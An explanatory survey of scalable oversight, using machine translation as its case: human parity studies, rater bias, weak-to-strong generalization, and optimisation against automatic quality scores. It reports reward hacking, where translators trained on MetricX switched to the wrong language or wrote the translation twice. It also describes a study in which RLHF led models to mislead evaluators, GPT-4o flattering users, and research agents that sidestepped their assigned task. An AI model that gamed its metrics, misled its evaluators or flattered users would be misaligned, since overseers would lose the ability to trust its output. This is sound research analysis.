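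The two teams later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One bilingual author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them, and found errors in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the human translator's. A second professional translation, which an editor had polished heavily for good English, had errors in 103. It left out meaningful words in 62 sentences, against the machine's 34, and professionals comparing whole articles didn't find it significantly more accurate than the machine's translation. Parity therefore also depends on which human translation the machine is compared with. By 2019 WMT was using only texts originally written in the source language and showing raters the surrounding document. Its raters then scored human English-Czech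 translation significantly above a system that had outscored the human version the year before.

### Marking errors instead of giving scores

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence about the raters themselves. It re-evaluated ten translations from each of two language pairs in the 2020 competition. Professional translators read whole documents and identified up to five errors in each segment, recording the type of each error, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. A major error added 5 points to the score, most minor errors added 1, and a minor punctuation error added 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. Three professionals rated every segment, and a lower average score meant a better translation.

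Freitag and colleagues compared this ranking with three others. Two came from separate groups of professionals and crowd workers, who rated the same translations on a seven-point scale, and the third came from the competition's official scores. For English to German, a mix of researchers and translators had produced the official scores. For Chinese to English, crowd workers had compared each translation with a human reference in English, without seeing the Chinese. The table shows where the human translations ranked.

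| Raters | English to German (three human versions) | Chinese to English (two human versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Official competition | 1st, 4th, 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 (only one scored) |
| Crowd workers, seven-point scale | 1st, 2nd, 5th of 10 | 2nd, 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 1st, 2nd, 3rd of 10 | 1st, 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, marking errors | 1st, 2nd, 3rd of 10 | 1st, 2nd of 10 |

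The human translations beat the best machine by large margins. In German, the two ordinary human translations lost 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment, and the best machine lost 2.02. In English, the human translations lost 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine lost 5.03. Most of the major errors were mistranslations, and in German the machines lost about four times as many points to them as the human translators did. The human translators were more prone to adding things that weren't in the original, perhaps because they put readability first.

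The official scores and the professionals' error scores have a correlation of about 0.52 for English to German and −0.69 for Chinese to English, calculated from the published averages and signed so that agreement is positive. The second figure is negative only because of the one human translation, which the professionals ranked above every machine and the crowd workers ranked last. Among the eight machine systems, the correlation is about 0.28. The crowd workers' scores were therefore a weak guide to which machine was better, and were misleading about how the human translation compared with the machines.

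Many automatic scores matched the professionals' ranking of the machines better than the official human scores did. But they were also less accurate at ranking human translations. When Freitag and colleagues included these in the ranking, the automatic scores' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for English.

Linguists produced the third German version by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could. It came last in the official ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less skilled raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

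### Random and systematic error

As in training a reward model, random errors largely cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors, which all go in the same direction, remain. If n people rate each of two translations, then

measured lead = true lead − bias + random error

and the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the bias stays the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a human translation deserves 80 points out of 100 and a machine translation deserves 75. One group of raters makes only random errors, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A second group makes random errors of the same size but also takes 8 points off the human translation because it departs from the wording of the original. On average, the first group will score the human translation 5 points higher than the machine translation, and the second will score it 3 points lower.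 The table gives the chance that the human translation gets the higher score.

| Ratings per translation | Random errors only | Random errors and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 37% |
| 100 | 96% | 14% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Collecting more ratings makes the first group's result more reliably right but the second group's more reliably wrong. If the bias were exactly 5 points, the two translations would tie on average no matter how many people rated them, and Microsoft's criterion would usually count that as parity. Adding a few experts would barely correct the average. If ten unbiased professionals joined 100 raters from the second group, the human translation's average lead would move only from −3 to about −2.3.

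The 2020 rankings look more like the second group. Random errors would have blurred the difference between human and machine translations, but they wouldn't have lowered the reworded German version's scores in particular. The raters must also have given too little weight to mistranslations, which largely determined the professionals' ranking. The evidence is limited because there were only five human versions, and because the official Chinese-English raters compared translations with a reference, so they could have marked down correct translations for being worded differently.

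The partly competent raters here seem to have favoured translations that followed the original closely, even where they were less natural. This makes sense because a rater with limited skill can check a literal translation almost word by word, but to check a free one she must decide whether two different expressions mean the same thing. In other settings, such raters may instead miss errors of meaning because the text is fluent.

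Skilled raters can also make systematic errors if they lack information. The professional translators who saw single sentences could not notice when names were translated inconsistently across sentences, and adding more translators under the same conditions would not have solved the problem.

For scalable oversight, this means supervisors who understand only part of the work may reward whatever they find easiest to follow. A reviewer might approve code that mirrors the specification line by line and reject a better design she can't match to it. Her colleagues may well agree with her, so agreement doesn't show they are right. The bilingual checkers in sandwiching experiments therefore also need to meet a higher standard. If Microsoft's raters had scored such an experiment on the same test set, they might have reported that the supervisors had succeeded completely.

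### Where machine translation stands now

The 2020 gap applies to systems that developers have since replaced. Recent evaluations have produced mixed results on whether current systems match professional translators. The differences on easier texts are now small, but people who compare translations closely still tend to prefer those that a person wrote or corrected.

WMT has moved to harder tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (2026), a developer's report, calls an older, widely used test set mostly "solved" and the 2026 one much harder. WMT now normally evaluates translations by marking their errors. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in the 2026 campaign marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and classed 49 percent as major.

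Comparisons with human translators have become harder to interpret because many translators now edit a machine's draft. *LocQE* (2026) reports that, in data from a localisation business, which adapts texts for different markets, annotators preferred the human-edited version in 61 percent of cases and the machine's version in 14 percent. This shows that people still improve on the draft, but it doesn't show how a translation written from scratch would compare.

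*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic judge in the 2026 competition gave one kind of human translation, edited machine output, an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entrant. Human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The editing may have produced better work. The judge may also penalise freer choices but not text that stays close to the original, as the less skilled raters apparently did in 2020. Its developers say that only human judgments can settle this.

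Literature is a demanding test because it often calls for free translation. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by a team of AI agents. Two people read about 30 pages of each novel in both versions. The readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63 percent), which could be chance. When they later compared short passages side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772 (68 percent), which is statistically significant. The two shares are similar, so the larger number of judgments probably explains much of the difference in significance.

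The readers identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases, and in 28 of 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. They judged the English without the original, so their preferences measure how well the translations read, not how faithful they are. In a small additional test with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five native speakers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. In one passage, the human translator used the Polish word for "obituary" and the machine wrote "posthumous press articles".

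Ferstler and colleagues also scored the English passages with two quality estimation models and a judge model. All three gave the machine translations higher scores, and their scores correlated weakly or negatively with the readers' choices.

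## Training translators against an automatic quality score

Automatic scores that overrate machine translations do limited harm if researchers only use them to compare finished translations. But developers also optimize for them. They have a translator produce several versions of a sentence, score each one, and either keep the highest-scoring version or train the translator to produce more like it. The score then plays the role of a supervisor who reads the language imperfectly.

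Most of these scores come from models trained on translations that people have rated. MetricX, one of the strongest, predicts how many error points professional translators would assign, from 0 (a perfect translation) to 25. COMET and xCOMET are similar. Some versions compare the translation with a human reference translation. Quality estimation (QE) versions, like the one the physicians used, need no reference, so developers can use them on any text.

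In a common training method, the translator produces a group of translations of one sentence, and each translation gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny lead in score into a large advantage. If seven of eight translations tie and the eighth scores higher by any amount, its advantage is about 2.5. A small flaw in the score can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

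### How selection concentrates a score's errors

Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 of every 100 translations a system produces deserve 80 points and score 80. The other one contains a fluent mistake, so it deserves 20 points but scores 95. Anyone who tested the score on a random sample of translations would find it right 99 percent of the time. If a developer samples n translations and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a mistake is

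1 − 0.99^n

| Translations sampled | Chance of keeping a mistake | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 89.5 | 42.0 |

Training a translator to maximize an automatic quality score favors translations that the score overrates, even though the score is as accurate on any given translation as it was before training. A test on ordinary translations is therefore poor evidence that the score is safe to use as a training target.

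Selecting translations by a flawed score can still help. If the score's errors are random and vary as much as the translations' true quality (a standard deviation of 10 points each), the best-scoring of 100 translations will score about 35 points above average, and its true quality will be about 18 points above average. The danger comes from large scoring errors that are rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to appear among the sampled translations.

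### Choosing among 128 translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence and used each of many scores to pick one. Picking by the QE version of MetricX reduced the average predicted error points across 14 language pairs from 1.16 to 0.35, and related scores also improved.

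Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected using a single score were generally no better than the model's default translation, which it builds by choosing the most likely next word at each step. In four cases they were significantly worse.

The selected translations tended to be fluent but less accurate. In Chinese user reviews, choosing by MetricX reduced raters' points for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised their points for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Both MetricX and xCOMET selected a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A rater gave this version 10 points for inaccuracy. MetricX predicted 0.26 for it and 0.66 for the default translation, which had no accuracy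 errors.

The selection method may have contributed. It compared each candidate with the other 127 as if they were reference translations, so a fluent mistake that many candidates shared could be selected without MetricX using the Chinese sentence.

Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations selected by a single score. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from fluency, which needs less improvement in newer models. Only one person rated each translation, so some of the smaller differences may be unreliable.

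### Training until the fault takes over

Training can make a fault more common with each round, while selection can only choose among faults that the translator already produces. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, an open model that translates about 100 languages, using the QE version of MetricX as the only reward. The share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 percent.

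MetricX takes the original and the translation as input, but not the language the user requested. In one example, the model had to translate an English sentence about gymnasts' safety into Chinese. MetricX predicted 2.4 error points for a Korean translation and 3.1 for an English paraphrase. It predicted the fewest, 2.1, for a Chinese translation with an invented claim that athletes could now concentrate on training without worrying about safety.

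A much smaller model exploited a stranger weakness in MetricX, which can also take a reference translation as part of its input. The model always wrote its translation twice, and MetricX treated the second copy as the reference. Unlike in the CodeNames experiment, nobody had rewarded either model for fooling the score.

Liu and colleagues then added two corrections. A language detector gives any translation in the wrong language the worst possible reward. A word-matching score penalises words in the original or the translation that have no match in the other. The table shows results for translation from a set of languages that includes English, Arabic and Swahili. The xCOMET figures count wrong-language output as a complete failure.

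| Reward used in training | Wrong language | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language detector | 4.0% | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, detector and word matching | 4.4% | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the detector added, xCOMET rose but BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell below its starting level. The translations were 27 percent longer than the human ones. Adding word matching brought them to within about 5 percent of the human length. But it also rewarded words copied from the source text, so the researchers needed another detector to exclude passages that mixed languages.

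The fully corrected reward produced better translations. Human annotators preferred the new model's translation in 42 percent of Azerbaijani-Portuguese comparisons and the original model's in 24 percent. For English-Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

However, the corrections depended on people who could recognize good output. Liu and colleagues chose the weight for word matching by comparing translations with human references. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but it also raised the error points predicted by MetricX from 4.4 to 5.3, so a developer guided by MetricX alone would have left word matching out.

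### Testing with the score used in training

A developer who optimises a score can't then use it to find out whether the translations improved. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a translator on the average of BLEU, COMET and a quality-estimation score called COMETKiwi, then reports the same three scores to measure quality. The translations may well be better, particularly as BLEU and COMET compare them with human references, but it is hard to know by how much.

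The usual precaution is to test with a different score. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found that this often isn't enough, because learned scores have similar designs and training data. When they used COMET to choose English-Chinese translations from 20 candidates, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 and COMETKiwi from 81.2 to 82.0, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

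BLEU alone can't show which of these is right, since it also penalises good translations that use different words. But Pombal and colleagues found that selection distorted the relationship between COMET scores and human ratings in a similar way. When a selected translation had the same character overlap with the human reference as the default one, its COMET score was still almost 2 points higher on average. Between ordinary systems, a lead of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time.

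Judge models had the same problem. When the judge model Prometheus selected Chinese-English translations, the average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Using a score only to choose training data was less risky. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million. On each QE score, the model trained on that score's selection did best, but these models also beat one trained on random pairs on most other scores.

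The organisers of the WMT translation competition warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic results may favour systems that use quality scores to select their output. They say a ranking based on human evaluation will replace these results.

### When human evaluators share the blind spot

Many people who read neither Korean nor Chinese would notice Korean text in place of Chinese. It would be worse if training produced faults that human evaluators also missed. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that raters approved more wrong answers about long passages, and more wrong programs, after RLHF. The raters, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

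For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
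|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard. Some of these programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were also harder to read.

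The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 88 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn reward mainly by sounding correct. When they gave the full passage to both a newer model and its reward model, training raised accuracy above 70 percent. They repeated only the general-preferences case, without the human evaluation. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun that experiment.

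Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check it. Their setup therefore represents supervision without reading the source. The result may be fragile even in that situation. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and again withheld most of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

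Human feedback has also gone wrong in a widely used product. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert treats the episode as an example of current training methods encouraging models to tell people what they want to hear. Here, at least, anyone who read the reply could see the fault.

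### Several scores, penalties and separate evaluators

Kovacs and colleagues got better translations by combining scores. They ranked the 128 candidates under each score in a group and kept the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found significantly fewer errors in the translations chosen by the most successful group than in the default translations, and that group came first in five of the six language pairs. In the example about the unshipped order, the out-of-stock version did poorly on two other scores, so the combination selected a better translation.

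As with a second back-translation, the benefit of a second score depends on its errors differing from the first's. In the invented example, suppose each score independently overrates a random 1 percent of translations, and a mistake is selected only if both overrate it. Both scores overrate only about one translation in 10,000, so the chance of keeping a mistake from 100 samples falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. If both overrate the same translations, the chance stays at 63 percent.

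Developers have also adopted the idea for training. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google combined several rewards, including MetricX, a second model that marks individual errors, and a third that judges whether the text sounds natural.

Penalties take less work, but they cover only faults that someone has already noticed. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) penalised output in the wrong language and translations of unusual length. Two years later, Liu and colleagues still had to deal with padding and copied words. A supervisor who can't read Chinese could have suggested a language check or a length limit, but would have had no reason to suggest a penalty for confusing "not shipped yet" with "not in stock".

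Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the target score. They trained a program to predict it from a range of other scores, using translations from systems that had not been optimised for the target score. They replaced an optimised system's actual score with the predicted one. On translations that people had rated, the predicted score ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading scores did for most language pairs. But if optimisation has inflated the other scores too, the prediction will also be too high.

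The score can also be updated repeatedly. *RIVAL* (2025) trains the translator and its reward model against each other in repeated rounds. Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of translations that a score has selected, and training a new score on them. They expect this to be slow and expensive, and the new score might work only for the translator and the selection method that produced its training data. The raters would also have to catch the mistakes that the old score missed.

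## Weak-to-strong generalization: small models supervising large ones

In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels usually performs better than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. If the effect were reliable, a supervisor who misses many mistakes could still train a good translator. They suggest that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task the supervisor wants it to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to judge whether a program does what the user asked for.

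### Three training runs

Each experiment starts with questions whose answers the researchers know. A small model, the supervisor, trains on the correct answers to half of the questions. It then labels the other half, usually with a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A large model, the student, trains on these labels. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, which shows how well the student could have done. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and this second copy that the student closes.

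The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50 percent. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move, and in reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

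Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2 (2019). In the detailed results, the median was lower, at about 25 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Adding a confidence loss term during training raised this to nearly 80 percent. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. When the size gap was large, PGR improved if the researchers used intermediate models, with each model labelling puzzles for the next larger one.

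Reward modelling had the worst result, a PGR of roughly 10 percent. This is the task that matters most for training chatbots and translators on human feedback. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which replies people preferred, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

A positive PGR doesn't guarantee that the training helped. In chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without that training.

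### The confidence loss

Ordinary training penalises the student for disagreeing with the supervisor, even where the student is right. The confidence loss also rewards the student for standing by its own opinion:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student's prediction, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student's prediction, student's rounded prediction)

Cross-entropy (CE) is a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The program rounds the predictions using a threshold set so that half of those in each batch become 1 and the rest become 0.

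Suppose the supervisor assigns an answer a 30 percent chance of being correct, and the student assigns it 90 percent. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's prediction rounds up to 1 and α is 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original prediction. The method also preserves mistakes when the student is confidently wrong. The rounding rule assumes that about half of the correct labels are "yes". Burns and colleagues say the method is practical only for tasks with few possible labels, so it could be used for choosing between two translations but not for writing one.

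Others have found smaller and less consistent gains. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a model with half a billion parameters supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of these, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, which showed little benefit at such sizes. Several other changes, including having the student relabel its own training data, also failed to help consistently. The group suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

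*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested a larger gap, with GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model. It compared the confidence loss with its own method, in which the student learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When the student probably can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR in percent.

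| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (questions about a passage) | CosmosQA (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 4 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 |
| Selective | 65 | 15 | 35 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2. With a better supervisor, it raised PGR on the same dataset from 18 to 33 percent. A developer without correct answers couldn't directly tell which case they were in. The selective method was better than these two in every comparison, but it needed some trusted labels too, because the student learned to recognise what it knew from correct answers to other questions. EleutherAI concludes more generally that even when a student happens to generalise well, someone has to verify this with a better signal than the supervision that trained it.

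### Which mistakes the student learns

With unlimited data, a student trained to match its supervisor's labels should eventually copy the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw the beginning of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. But finding the peak required correct labels, and using the weak labels to decide when to stop captured only part of the gain.

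Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This was encouraging, and surprising because larger students have more capacity to copy mistakes. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes don't follow a pattern that comes naturally to a large model. According to EleutherAI, the evidence competes with the student's prior expectations, because the labels fit the supervisor's crude rules better than the real task, but the student starts out more inclined towards the task.

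Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns directly. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features. Students could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and they were barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, students were much more accurate than the labels. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a fairly poor guide to what its student will learn.

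Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the consequences for choosing among supervisors. They measure mistakes by average squared error and study students simple enough to analyse exactly. In the basic case, the supervisor's error has two parts: a part that follows patterns the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that doesn't, which it filters out. So

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

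student's error = A + inherited part

where A is the error the student would make even after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that one supervisor has an error of 9, of which the student inherits 1, and another has an error of 4, all of which the student inherits. The first supervisor is much less accurate but trains the better student, with an error of A + 1 instead of A + 4.

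A developer generally can't detect this split without correct answers. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels and all other unlabelled evidence are identical, but the best weighting of the supervisors is reversed. Some correct labels are enough to tell which weighting is better, and the number required depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on how complex the student is. The proofs cover only students whose training responds linearly to the labels, and the experiments use synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

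### Unfamiliar material and wide gaps

In the original experiments, the supervisor had trained on the same kind of questions it later labelled. A human supervising a superhuman system may have no experience with the kind of questions they have to judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of these corruptions, the student performed worse than its supervisor.

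They also tested more natural changes, using images from wildlife cameras in new places, tissue images from another hospital, and satellite images from another period. On average, the supervisors were right 45.6 percent of the time and their students 46.8 percent, while the same student model reached 81.2 percent when trained with correct labels. The average PGR was 1.8 percent, compared with about 60 percent on familiar photographs. PGR was higher on text tasks, ranging from 11 to 50 percent on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers and medical exam questions from another country.

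Their remedy uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, PGR on the image tasks rose to 16 percent, and the student usually gave most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing a correct answer. This is impressive, but a PGR of 16 percent leaves most of the gap open. The supervisors in the main experiments also differed only in their random starting points, and changing their weights cannot remove a mistake they all make.

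The size of the gap between supervisor and student also matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used image classifiers at different stages of training as supervisors for one strong model. PGR was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student could become and fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks. It's unclear which pattern a superhuman system would follow.

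Theory doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the assumptions. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified model in which the labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns the task or does no better than guessing.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic about current methods. They treat a model's output as a mixture of several ways of responding, and assume that alignment changes only how often the model uses each. They prove that two methods leave an error that more data can't remove. The first trains the strong model on the weak labels. The second, label refinement, shows the strong model some weak labels as examples and has it write better ones.

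Refinement falls short because the strong model can misjudge which style the developer wants. Suppose the developer wants formal translations, and the weak examples are formal but clumsy. If the strong model correctly infers the formal style nine times out of ten, a tenth of the refined labels will be in the wrong style, however many sentences it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues describe another procedure that would remove this error under their assumptions, but they present it as an ideal and doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

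### Models that research the problem

In an Anthropic study, copies of Claude searched for better methods and reached a PGR of 0.97. The task was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, similar to the one on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. The work took the agents a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe several of the methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, most of which rely heavily on the strong model's existing knowledge. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the strong model's internal activity that seems to separate true statements from false ones, and relies on the weak labels that agree with it. It then adjusts the strong model until its verdict stays the same when the two replies swap places, a check that doesn't require correct answers.

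The researchers then applied two methods developed on chat to new tasks, retuning only their settings. Anthropic reports that the better method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of only half a point. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the most effective one, but the detailed report identifies it as one that had reached 0.78. The method estimates how reliable the weak label is on each question and combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference. Sonnet 4's base model had only faint preferences when it had to choose with a single word, so there was little to combine. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way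 of asking would have helped.

Some agents found ways to avoid the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and used the most common answer to each question, because it was usually correct. In coding, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They also found that limiting agents' requests for PGR scores suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten requests in hundreds of hours.

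Li and Cai's result suggests that the agents gained a lot from being able to request scores, since a few correct labels can distinguish between supervisors that otherwise look equally good.

### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments probably make the problem look easier than it is. The first is imitation saliency, meaning how easily the student can learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors instead of doing the task. Nothing in particular would have made their student models good at predicting a small model's errors. A superhuman system will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people think. If people then train it on their judgments, it may most easily learn to say whatever they would approve of.

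To see how bad this could get, they made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, but it means the main results depend on copying being hard.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data contained human text about many of the tasks, very probably including science questions with their answers. The weak labels may only have elicited skills that people had demonstrated in that text. No human text demonstrates a superhuman skill, so if a model has one, it might be harder to elicit.

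Burns and colleagues tested for the effect without leakage by using strong image models that had learned from images alone and had never seen a category label. An older classifier, AlexNet, supervised them and was right 56.6 percent of the time. The better student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of about 42 percent. So leakage isn't the whole explanation, although recognising objects in photographs is still an ordinary human skill.

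They also left open whether a weakly trained reward model would stay reliable if a chatbot were trained to score well on it. They measured only how often it picked the right reply from a fixed pair. MetricX gives reason to worry, because it rewarded Korean text in place of Chinese even though it had the benefit of professional ratings. Jeon and colleagues went a little further by training a text generator directly on a weak model's preferences. As judged by GPT-4o, its win rate was 61.4 percent, compared with 59.8 for the supervisor and 67.0 for a generator trained on correct preferences. But their method learns from a fixed set of replies, so it doesn't keep searching for new ones that the reward model overrates, as happened with MetricX.

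### A version with an unread language

The same three runs could use a gap in language instead of model size. The task might be to pick the better of two Chinese translations of an English sentence. It has two possible answers, so the confidence loss would apply, and bilingual people can provide the correct answers.

| Run | Original experiment | Language version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A small model trains on correct answers, then labels new questions | A model with very little Chinese learns to judge translations, then labels Chinese pairs |
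| Student | A large model trains on those labels | A model fluent in Chinese trains on those labels |
| Ceiling | The same large model trains on correct answers | The same fluent model trains on bilinguals' choices |

Ideally, the supervisor and the student would be the same size and differ only in how much Chinese text they were trained on. If the supervisor were also smaller, the result would reflect both its weaker Chinese and its lower general ability. Removing all Chinese from the training text is difficult, but researchers could use a simple Chinese test to measure how much the supervisor still learned.

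Researchers would also have to decide how to train the supervisor to judge translations. If they followed Burns and colleagues exactly, they would train it on bilinguals' choices between Chinese translations. This keeps the comparison simple but gives the supervisor help that nobody could give to the overseer of a superhuman system. A stricter version would train it on translations into languages it knows, such as Spanish, and then have it judge Chinese. The supervisor would then be labelling unfamiliar material, as in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, and the results could be much worse.

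If the supervisor labels only the short sentences it can more or less follow, the student may not learn to handle longer ones. Burns and colleagues tried something similar in chess by training models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

As in sandwiching, researchers would also need to measure how often the fluent model chooses correctly when simply asked. In the earlier invented example with a PGR of 0.6, the model trained on the English speaker's choices chose correctly in about 72 percent of pairs. If it would have chosen correctly in about 74 percent without that training, her supervision made it less accurate.

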